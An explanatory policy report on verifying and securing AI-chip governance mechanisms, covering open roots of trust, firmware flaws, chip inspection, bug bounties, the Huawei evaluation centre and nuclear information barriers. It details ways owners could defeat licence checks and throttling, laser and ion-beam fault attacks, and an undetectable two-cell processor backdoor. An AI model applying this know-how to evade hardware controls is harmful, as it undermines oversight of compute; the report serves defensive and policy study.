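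This removes the weakness that Nvidia's design needed secrecy to cover. If every kind of work counts, disguising the work achieves nothing, so the counting rule can be public. Petrie specifies that a chip would check that the licence carries the regulator's signature, names that particular chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.

Petrie concedes that a firmware version would be open to physical attack but, like Ansari, thinks such attacks might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Petrie would address Rohlf's main worry, a firmware flaw that works on all of them, by testing each release thoroughly and, if a flaw still turns up, fixing it and having owners update. Refusing new licences to chips without the fix would not pressure an owner who had already used the flaw to disable the licence check.

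There is also little evidence on how hard it would be to get around the basic step of slowing a chip down. A year after both papers, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to study how owners might circumvent throttling on current chips and how to resist such attempts. Petrie recommended that independent auditors review the design and that researchers with no ties to the manufacturers try to break it, because chipmakers might prefer to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers.

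## Open-source roots of trust: OpenTitan and Caliptra

Independent researchers can already examine two roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, because the companies behind them publish the source code. OpenTitan is a complete security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor. Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into their own data-centre processors. Nvidia is one of the four companies that lead Caliptra, although it kept its mining limiter closed.

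OpenTitan and Caliptra both provide the protected keys and attestation that a governance mechanism would need, though neither project aims to restrict how people use a chip.

### Who publishes what

Google developed OpenTitan with several partners, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains it. Its public repository contains RTL, firmware, documentation and tests for a design named Earl Grey. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, and companies can buy the chip or manufacture it themselves.

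Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD launched Caliptra in October 2022 (Shah 2022, *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*). The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, hosts the code. The project has produced a public specification and open-source RTL and firmware (CHIPS Alliance 2025). Anyone can contribute to or use the design, but a committee of the four founders decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Any three of them can therefore outvote the fourth, and no company can change the shared design alone. However, each chipmaker signs the firmware for its own chips, so it could add code or leave out a fix without a vote.

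### From first code to signed attestation

Measured boot adds to secure boot a record of which firmware ran. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe the process in Caliptra. With some intermediate keys left out, it works like this:

1. At power-up, Caliptra runs code from its unchangeable ROM. This code can use a secret unique to the chip, *S*₀.
2. The ROM code checks the signature on a list of approved firmware hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip refuses firmware that does not match the list.
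3. The ROM code combines the hash of the first firmware stage, *F*₁, with the chip's secret to derive a new one: *S*₁ = KDF(*S*₀, H(*F*₁)). KDF is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from *S*₁ to *S*₀.
4. The first stage does the same for the second, the Runtime firmware that handles requests while the chip is on: *S*₂ = KDF(*S*₁, H(*F*₂)).
5. Each secret yields a signing key, and each key certifies the next, in a chain that starts with an identity the manufacturer vouches for.
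6. A verifier sends a new random number. Caliptra signs it together with the firmware hashes, and the verifier checks the chain and compares the hashes with the versions it accepts.

If an owner manages to get the chip to run an altered Runtime, H(*F*₂) changes, so *S*₂ and its signing key change too, and the altered firmware cannot sign as the approved version. This protection holds even if the owner has read the whole design, as long as the chip's secret and the manufacturer's signing key stay private. Publishing the design also lets the verifier match each hash to readable source code, provided the chipmaker used the published version unchanged.

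The guarantee fails if the chip runs different firmware from the firmware it measured. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a Caliptra flaw of this kind. An attacker who had already compromised another controller on the chip could change the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded, and attestation would still report the approved version. In an AI chip, a flaw like this could hide a modified licence check from the regulator.

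OpenTitan gives its buyers more control than a regulator might want. Its ROM accepts a first firmware stage signed with the chip creator's keys, and that stage then loads firmware signed by the owner. Google presents this as an advantage because buyers can decide when to update. A licence check would have to be in the creator's stage, where the owner could not replace it.

### Products that use them

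OpenTitan began shipping in Chromebooks in March 2026, on a chip made by Nuvoton. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* reports that only a small number of models use the chip, and names two versions of a Dell Chromebook 11. Google gave no shipment figures. It expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026.

According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos, a start-up that designs data-centre processors, announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, another OpenTitan design. Provisioning loads a chip with its keys and identity, which is a step towards a product but not evidence of sales.

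Caliptra's deployment is harder to establish. MacDonald and colleagues list it among open designs shipping in production but do not name a product or give a shipment volume. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI processors, among the chips it targets. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale in late 2026 contains it. In 2022, soon after the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, networking chip and storage controller that suppliers sold to their data centres. Such a rule would put an open root of trust into AI chips without any government asking for it, but the prediction is not evidence that the two companies adopted it.

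### Who found the flaws

MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 295 changes to Caliptra's code made between a March 2026 release and late October. They found that those changes fixed 34 security-relevant bugs in the core firmware. Only five of the bugs had a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a disclosed flaw. Some of the rest affected unfinished features or extra layers of protection, and such bugs would not normally need an announcement. Even so, anyone who judged Caliptra by its advisories would have seen about one bug in seven. Attackers can read the other fixes in the public repository, possibly before owners have installed them.

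The summer's advisories covered flaws of very different severity.

| Advisory | What an attacker could do | Number reserved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Get round the check on another controller's firmware during an update | 8 April | 23 June |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Alter part of an encrypted message undetected | 16 April | 23 June |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Stop Caliptra from responding | 28 April | 22 July |
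| CVE-2026-11835 | Bypass secure boot while attestation looked normal | 9 June | 4 August |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Use one chip's debugging permission on another | Not given | 4 August |

The first four took between 56 and 85 days from reservation to publication. Developers may correct the code well before they announce the flaw, so these intervals do not measure the time to a fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) covers an error in firmware versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 but does not give the date of the first report.

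OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) rates the severity of the last flaw in the table at only 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker would need access to the service that signs debugging permissions. An AI chip regulator might rate it higher, since requiring a separate permission for each chip is the main defence against a class break.

People close to the project found most of the flaws whose finders are known. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) credits Nvidia, one of Caliptra's founders, with the discovery. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes a flaw that MacDonald and colleagues found with an early version of their tool, when four of the five researchers were at Google. The four founders could have reviewed each other's code without showing it to anyone else, so these discoveries are better evidence for the value of cooperation between rivals than for the value of publishing the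 code.

The finished tool, Mjolnir, uses AI agents to search for bugs. One agent summarises the project's design and its intended protections, others examine the source files, and a reviewing agent tries to reject what they report. Another agent then writes a test to reproduce each remaining bug. Maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project, OpenPRoT. The total overstates the number of separate bugs, because 37 findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates. A finding could also be a missing safeguard that matters only if an attacker has another way in.

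Eight of the confirmed findings were in OpenTitan, three in firmware and five in the top level of the Earl Grey RTL. The RTL scan cost $146, or about $29 for each confirmed bug. A government could run the same scan on the published code without disclosing the results. It would still have to turn a bug into a working attack, but it wouldn't have to pay for the reverse engineering that a closed design requires. The defenders' advantage is that they can scan code before it goes into a chip. Three projects have used Mjolnir to check more than 800 proposed changes in four months.

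A scan that finds no bugs is weak evidence that a design has none. In the test on Caliptra's 34 known bugs, Mjolnir found 17 with the better of two AI models. In five scans of one piece of firmware with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. An attacker who scans the code again may therefore find a flaw that the defenders' scan missed, much as in Anderson's example, where the attacker needs only one.

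Academics outside the project have also used OpenTitan as test material. *LASHED* (2025) included OpenTitan's RTL, about 171,000 lines, in an automated search for common hardware weaknesses. Participants in the Hack@DAC contests of 2024 and 2025 and Hack@CHES in 2025 looked for bugs in a version of OpenTitan, but the organisers had planted bugs in it, according to *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Contest results are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws the real design has, but the contests give researchers practice on it, and planted bugs show what a search method misses.

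Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested actual chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to extract keys by measuring the chip's emissions and to disrupt its calculations with a laser. The institute says the work led to several hardening measures, but its public account does not list the weaknesses it found. Google and lowRISC took part in the evaluation, and lowRISC supplied special test firmware. Fraunhofer has joined the OpenTitan coalition, so it is not a fully independent evaluator. Others can check some of the institute's work because OpenTitan publishes the test software along with the design.

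Some of OpenTitan's protections against such attacks work even when the attacker knows about them. Software normally stores "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, so a laser pulse that flips one bit can turn a failed check into a passed one. OpenTitan's boot code uses the hexadecimal values 739 and 1D4 instead, which differ in eight bits. An attacker who has read the code still has to flip all eight, and the program then checks the value again.

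It is uncertain how many of these flaws reached finished chips. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* places the secure boot flaw in Caliptra's unpatchable ROM but names no affected product. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details of their new findings until the projects fix them. Owners of the new Chromebooks therefore cannot tell whether their chips contain any of the five RTL bugs.

### What stays closed

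Published RTL omits much of a physical chip. A presentation on Caliptra at Hot Chips (2023), an industry conference, shows that its root of trust also needs fuses, memory, analogue circuits and a source of random numbers. The chipmaker or its suppliers normally provide these.

| Part | Who usually holds it | Why it stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cells, the ready-made logic gates from which a chip is assembled | The foundry, the company that manufactures the chip | Confidentiality agreements |
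| Memory, fuses and analogue circuits | The chipmaker or its suppliers | Commercial value |
| Physical layout | The chipmaker and the foundry | It reveals the foundry's cells |
| Tamper sensor settings | The chipmaker | They might help an intruder avoid an alarm |
| Production signing keys | The chipmaker | Anyone who has them can approve firmware |

Only the keys are secrets in Kerckhoffs's sense. Most of the other unpublished parts are private for commercial reasons, so a chipmaker that wanted to publish everything would need its foundry's permission. The sensor settings are closer to security through obscurity, because a reader of the RTL can see what the chip does when an alarm goes off but not necessarily what voltage or temperature triggers it.

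TROPIC01, a secure element from Tropic Square, comes closer to a fully open product. A secure element is a small chip that stores keys for another device, such as the Trezor Safe 7 cryptocurrency wallet, which now uses TROPIC01 to protect users' money. Manufacturers such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics usually share detailed documents about their secure elements only with customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Tropic Square's co-founder Jan Pleskac argues in Electronic Specifier's *Tropic Square launches industry's first open secure element* that engineers cannot confirm whether such chips contain backdoors.

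Even TROPIC01 is not completely open. According to a reader's comment on CNX Software's *Tropic Square TROPIC01 is an auditable, open architecture, tamper-proof RISC-V secure element* (2025), anyone can review all the firmware, including the ROM, but only most of the hardware design. The chip also has attack sensors and an active shield, a mesh of wires over the circuit that detects cutting or probing.

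A buyer chooses partly between reading the design and relying on a laboratory's certificate. Certification did not reveal Infineon's timing leak. If the chip had been open, Roche could have looked for the leak in the firmware itself. But few buyers can evaluate a cryptographic chip themselves, and an open chip loses the points that Common Criteria awards for keeping the design confidential.

### From source to silicon

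Published RTL does not show that a particular chip was made from it. Software translates the RTL into standard cells, engineers arrange the cells into a layout, and a foundry makes the chip from that layout. Someone could add or swap a few cells at any of these stages, and attestation cannot reliably reveal the change.

An inspector can instead open a sample chip, photograph its lowest layers with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method by Endres Puschner and colleagues on four chips from different manufacturing generations. The chips already existed, so one researcher altered the design files to create 40 small mismatches. The others searched without knowing what or where the mismatches were, and found 37. They also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million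 cells.

The three misses were all on the chip with the smallest features. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out why. They give results by generation for 24 of the changes, six per chip, each of which replaced one standard cell with another.

| Feature size | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
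|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It found every swap, but on the 65 nm chip it misclassified bright specks as vias and raised thousands of false alarms.

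The method found all 24 swaps, but it could miss a carefully chosen one. Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with opposite functions have identical via patterns, including five pairs in the 28 nm library. To demonstrate the risk, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, the small processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version made the processor give every program full privileges, and the method could not have detected the change. They simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it.

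Better microscopes alone would not solve this, because the cells themselves look alike. More elaborate imaging might reveal differences in how the silicon is treated, but covering a whole chip that way would be expensive. It would be cheaper for designers to avoid the confusable cells from the start, so that a swapped-in cell would look different from the one in the layout. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 per cent.

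AI chips would be much harder to inspect than the test chips. Their features are far smaller than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as they shrink. At the 2023 study's false alarm rate of about one cell in 3,000, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms for people to check. Inspectors could check only the root of trust, but an attacker might then alter a circuit it controls, such as the one that slows an unlicensed chip.

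Inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can test only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. If a foundry altered every chip, inspecting one would be enough, provided the change was visible. If it altered a fraction *f* of them, the probability that *n* randomly chosen chips would all be unaltered is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a change in 1 per cent of chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 300. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $9 million.

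For now, the public cannot make this comparison for OpenTitan, even though anyone can read its RTL. The comparison requires the layout, which contains the foundry's confidential cells. A foreign government that wanted to check its chips would have to persuade the manufacturer to show it the layout privately.

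## Paying outsiders to attack a published design

ETSI published the TETRA protocol, and nobody reported its most serious flaw for more than 25 years. A company can pay people to study its design sooner. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw, and a hacking challenge is a bounty with a set target and a deadline. With either one, the company is trying to buy the extra outside testing that publication needs in Anderson's model.

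### A secret in a one-dollar chip

In August 2024 the British computer maker Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a small processor for controlling devices that sells for about $1.10. It has secure boot, memory that owners can write only once, and detectors that halt the chip if someone disturbs its power supply. The company published a detailed manual, the boot ROM's source code, and instructions for storing a 128-bit secret in the write-once memory and locking the chip. It invited people to extract the secret, and announced in *Can you hack our new chip* that the contest had opened at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and would last 30 days.

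Raspberry Pi offered a $10,000 prize for a successful attack on its chip, but nobody claimed it in time. The company's *Security through transparency* recounts that Raspberry Pi then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year, by which time it had four valid entries. It had promised a single prize but paid the full amount for each entry, $80,000 in total. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip separately, found a fifth attack. If the contest had closed after its first month, the chip would have looked much more secure than it was.

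| Finder | Kind of attack | Where the weakness was | Fixed in the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting power to the memory | Start-up circuit | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Disturbing the supply voltage | Boot code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | Boot code | Yes |
| IOActive, a security company | Imaging with an ion beam | Write-once memory | No |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulse | Boot code | Yes |

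All five attacks required physical access to the chip, which the owner of an AI chip would have. Three exploited published boot code, so publication probably helped the people who found them. The other two exploited circuits whose designs were not public.

Some of the equipment was cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts commercial laser stations at up to $150,000, but Courdesses built his own, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such home-made systems at under €1,000. IOActive used an ion-beam microscope, which *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) prices at several hundred thousand dollars, though a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator.

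The ion-beam attack is also a useful test of how much protection secrecy provides. Raspberry Pi had licensed the memory from Synopsys, which advertised the memory's contents as virtually impossible to read by physical attack. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to reverse-engineer the memory and develop the method, and one or two days for each chip after that. Even if the attacker rented the microscope and operator for every working hour, at $600 an hour, development would cost at most $48,000 and each later chip at most $9,600.

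At that price, reading a key shared by 100,000 chips would cost $9,600 and ruin one chip, while reading a different key from each chip would cost $960 million and ruin all of them.

### The revised chip and the second challenge

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a corrected chip, the A4, about a year after the original launch. Engineers had fixed four of the five flaws by changing only the wiring layers that connect the chip's logic gates. For the memory flaw, the company promised advice on storing secrets in a form the imaging could not easily separate. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock.

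By then Raspberry Pi had sold over half a million boards carrying the RP2350, and nobody can rewrite the boot ROM on chips already in use. Changing the chip's settings blocks some of the attacks, but when the results were published, no such remedy existed for Courdesses's or Cullen's. In a comment under the results, the chief executive, Eben Upton, accepted that the best balance between openness and secrecy may shift as more vulnerable devices enter use. Raspberry Pi had at least started its contest in the month the chip went on sale, but a maker of AI chips would do better to hold one on early samples, before mass production.

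The second challenge, launched with the A4, offered $20,000 for extracting an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use or emissions. Nobody had won after almost six months, so Raspberry Pi switched off one of the defences and later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that the company's own testers could tell two extreme keys apart but could not narrow down an ordinary one. This is more informative than the lack of a winner because it shows what the testers tried and how far they got.

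In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security team of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, broke the A4 with a different attack, using a laser to recover a secret from it. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000. So the revision may have made laser attacks much more expensive, but a team that already owns a good laboratory has little reason to test whether cheaper equipment would work. The second challenge was about leaks from encryption and did not cover this kind of attack.

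Three months earlier, the same team had used a laser to bypass the firmware signature check on TROPIC01, the mostly open secure element, according to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026). Ledger competes with Trezor, whose wallet contains that chip. Commercial rivalry can therefore motivate scrutiny that a $20,000 prize may not.

### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss law requires online voting systems to be published and covered by a bug bounty, largely because of events in 2019. That February, Swiss Post released the source code of a new voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. It also invited the public to attack a test installation for four weeks, offering up to 150,000 francs in rewards. About 3,200 people signed up. None of them broke in, and Swiss Post confirmed only 16 minor findings.

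People reading the code found the serious flaws. Swiss Post had set conditions for access that some researchers refused to accept, but a copy leaked. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the code outside the official test and announced their first finding on 12 March.

To keep votes secret, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted ballots, and each must prove that it has not replaced any. The proof depends on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. In simplified form, a server commits to a value *m* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing

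C = gᵐhʳ,

where *g* and *h* are fixed constants. It should be unable to claim later that the envelope held anything else. But if the server knows a number *x* such that *h* = *g*ˣ, it can open the same *C* as any other value *m*′ by using

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x.

Swiss Post's code let the server generate the constants in a way that would reveal such numbers to it. A corrupt server could therefore have changed votes and still produced a valid proof. This is the same kind of trapdoor as in Dual_EC_DRBG, and the same safeguard would have prevented it.

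Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control of its servers. That was true, but the proof was meant to protect voters in that case. Swiss Post also said that the error had been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same problem independently. Pointing out the flaw in private had not been enough to get it fixed, whereas publication led three sets of researchers to it within weeks.

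Lewis, Pereira and Teague then found that a server could also fake the proof of correct decryption and so spoil valid votes. Another flaw affected the version four cantons already used. Swiss Post suspended that version at the end of March, before the vote in May.

Swiss federal rules in force since July 2022 require a voting system's operator to publish its source code and documentation and to reward people who report flaws. Swiss Post offers up to about 250,000 francs for a way to alter votes undetected. It has paid for lesser findings but has not announced a winner of the top award. About 3,400 people took part in another public attack in 2022, and none got into the system. Three cantons resumed online voting in June 2023. Given what the 2019 test missed, the continuing access to the code is probably more useful than the failed break-ins.

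### Apple's compiled middle course

Apple publishes less than Swiss Post but pays more. It releases nearly all the server software for Private Cloud Compute in compiled form, including the bootloader and the security processor's firmware, which Apple normally encrypts. It has published source code for only a few components, such as the one that handles attestation, and it keeps the circuit designs private.

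Since October 2024 the bounty has offered $1 million for remotely running code with full privileges on a server and $250,000 for remotely obtaining users' request data. It also offers $100,000 for running software that is not in the log and $50,000, the smallest listed award, for accidental disclosure of data.

The log would be useful even to someone who never looks for flaws. If an AI chip accepted only firmware whose hash was in a public log, the manufacturer could still issue a harmful update, but it could not secretly send one customer a special version, which a foreign buyer might reasonably fear. Outsiders could also study every release in compiled form. However, Apple wants the protection on its servers to hold, as Google does for its own data-centre chips, while the owner of a governed chip may not want its protection to hold.

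### When a state can pay more

Someone who finds a flaw can report it or sell it. Suppose the bounty is *B*, public credit is worth *V* to the finder, a buyer offers *S*, and *C* stands for the legal risk and moral discomfort of selling. On those terms the finder reports the flaw if

B + V > S − C.

The RP2350 prize had a small *B*. Its $20,000 would pay one person for about five weeks at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for TETRA's researchers. Muench said the challenge took him months, so credit must have mattered to him and the others, as it does in public cipher competitions.

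A vendor can raise *B*, and it can raise *V* by letting finders publish, but it can't control *S*. In 2023 a Russian broker advertised up to $20 million for a set of flaws that could be used to take over a phone. If a state could use a bypass to unlock 100,000 AI chips, and each chip were worth just $1,000 more to it unlocked, the bypass would be worth $100 million to that state. That is 100 times Apple's top award for Private Cloud Compute, and no bounty is likely to match it.

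A bounty can still help, because many researchers would never sell a flaw to a state at any price, and one of them may find the same flaw the state has. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret software exploits and estimated that outsiders independently discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year. At that rate, a state's secret flaw would have a 21 per cent chance of being discovered within four years. A bounty that doubled the rate would raise the chance to 38 per cent, so the flaw would still be more likely to stay secret than to be found.

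AI is changing the price of software flaws faster than the price of laboratory work. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system produced 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel at roughly $1,279 each. Each gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. The contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for this type of flaw. A root of trust has far less code than Linux, so its flaws should be rarer and more expensive. Even so, a chipmaker should probably pay to scan its own firmware first and save the prizes for what the scans miss.

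Hardware researchers also need samples to destroy. Twenty AI chips at $30,000 each would cost an academic team $600,000, while RP2350 entrants could ruin a chip for about a dollar. The vendor could donate chips, much as Apple has lent specially unlocked iPhones to researchers since 2020. It could also put the root of trust alone on a cheap test chip, although a chip made with an older process might react differently to a laser.

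Vendors usually address legal risk by offering safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow their rules. US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks but has an exemption for good-faith security research. A vendor's promise would not bind a government, so a regulator that wanted outsiders to attack an export-control mechanism would have to give its own assurance.

### What AI chip vendors pay for

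Intel, which sells AI accelerators as well as ordinary processors, has offered up to $100,000 for hardware flaws and $30,000 for firmware flaws. In 2018, after the discovery of serious leaks in its processors, it temporarily offered up to $250,000 for similar leaks. AMD opened its bounty to the public in 2024 and offered up to $30,000 for flaws in hardware, firmware and software. For years, Nvidia told researchers that it had no bounty and offered public acknowledgement instead. It is unclear whether it now pays for GPU firmware or hardware flaws under a private arrangement. Google has large bounties for its cloud services and phones, including up to $1 million for an attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones. But it mostly rents out its TPUs, so few outsiders have one they can take apart.

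Even when these programmes cover hardware, they may exclude attacks by someone who has the machine. In October 2025 academics disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. It exposed attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and let the researchers undermine Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. A bounty for a governance mechanism would have to pay for such attacks, since a smuggler or a state would have the server in its own building.

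## Showing a design only to chosen reviewers

A chipmaker that does not want to publish a design can show it to a few chosen reviewers. Britain tried this with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment was common in British phone and broadband networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Reviewers there could read source code that Huawei did not make public.

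The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre and reported on it every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

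### What the reviewers found

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, an average of at most about one person-year per product. The centre told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems.

Many of the problems were basic. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. A later version had only six complete copies but still appeared to include code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

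Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether it will fit in the available memory. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to the main group of copying functions used unsafe versions. Some source code gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, and the oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. A reviewer who read only the source might have believed the name, but the compiled program would show which function actually ran.

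The NCSC did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the report confirmed that Huawei equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The report did not establish this, because a deliberate flaw can look like a careless one and the reviewers could not show that they had read the right code. The programmer John Gilmore (2020) wrote in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* that the flaws were typical of the whole industry. He may have been right, since the board measured Huawei against good practice and did not compare its code with competitors' code.

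### Matching the source to the software in use

Reading source code reveals little about a network unless that code produced the software running there. Reviewers can check this if the build is reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. They compile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the software on the equipment. Builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that inserts the date. The centre therefore aimed for a slightly weaker standard called binary equivalence, which allowed differences that the reviewers could explain.

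According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei delivered the missing code in 2017. The reviewers and Huawei's engineers then examined four products and could not reliably get the same result twice from the same source, the board reported in its *Annual Report 2018*. After considerable work they corrected the process for one product, but no British operator could install the corrected version because it depended on other software versions that the networks did not have.

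The centre traced the trouble to the way Huawei compiled its software. Some of the tools were unpredictable, and some changed their output according to the computer's settings. The virtual machines Huawei used for the builds also contained leftovers from earlier builds. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, but Huawei had achieved this as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all network products it officially released in Britain from December 2020.

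An AI chipmaker could avoid this delay by making its firmware reproducible from the start. Chosen reviewers could then publish the hash of the version they approved, and a buyer could compare it with the hash in a chip's attestation without seeing any source code. The comparison would not show that the approved code was good, nor would it cover the circuits, which inspectors have to match to their source separately.

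### How much the board would vouch for

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations in assuring the government that risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board gave only "limited assurance", because it could not trace the reviewed code to the software in British networks. It had also learned that the supplier of some security-critical components would stop supporting them before the products containing them reached end of life.

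The Strategist's *Huawei*, an article from an Australian policy institute, pointed out that much of the centre's testing might therefore be irrelevant to the equipment in use. This is a bigger problem for clean results than for the flaws the centre found, because reviewers can test a suspected flaw on the equipment in use, but finding no flaws in one program is very weak evidence that a different program has none.

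Even the limited assurance depended on knowing the equipment's defects well. As a last resort, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair products already in Britain, but it expected new products to be harder to manage. The board's *Annual Report 2021* reported progress on binary equivalence and on repairing known flaws, but no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

The arrangement was also vulnerable to events outside the laboratory. After US sanctions in 2019, Huawei began replacing American components, so the centre had more hardware to analyse. The US tightened the sanctions in 2020, and the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it doubted that it could still vouch for them. A contractual matter that year also limited the NCSC's choice of products to review, although the board considered that freedom vital. A government that relies on a laboratory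 owned by the vendor should probably settle such rights in advance.

### A measuring device that neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of this problem, because the reviewer and the owner may be military rivals. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could do this, but its readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. A Princeton researcher points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the host country builds the detector and controls the room, it can make the detector approve anything.

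An information barrier analyses the secret readings and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the two checks it needs. Certification assures the host that the device cannot leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. Authentication assures the inspector that the result comes from a genuine measurement and not a hidden switch.

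Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector might choose that warhead at random from a missile or aircraft. But the template is secret, so someone has to store it where the host cannot alter it and the inspector cannot read it.

The two checks also conflict over who may handle the device. The inspector wants to take it apart after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets, so the host will want to keep it. If the inspector examines it beforehand and hands it back, the host may alter it. Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after some 30 years of research, no system had satisfied both sides.

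### Choosing units at random

Random selection can ease the conflict over access. The parties agree on a design and make a large batch of identical units. Before any unit goes near a warhead, the inspector picks some at random and takes them away to dismantle. The host can do the same to look for leaks. The inspector then picks another unit at random for the measurement, and the host keeps that one afterwards.

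Suppose the host has secretly altered 5 per cent of a large batch. If the inspector dismantles 60 units, the probability that all of them are unaltered is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered unit. Even if the host escapes detection, the unit chosen for the measurement has only a 5 per cent chance of being altered. The chance that the host escapes detection and uses an altered unit is about 0.046 × 0.05 = 0.0023, or 1 in 430.

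The number of units the inspector must destroy depends on the share of altered units and hardly at all on batch size, so about 60 would also be enough for 100,000 AI chips. But the calculation assumes that dismantling an altered unit always reveals the change. If it does so only half the time, destroying 60 units gives a 78 per cent chance of finding an alteration, and the inspector needs to destroy about 120 to get back to 95 per cent.

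Sampling also cannot find a flaw in the design that both parties accepted, because units with the flaw still match the design. The inspector therefore needs to understand the design as well as test the units.

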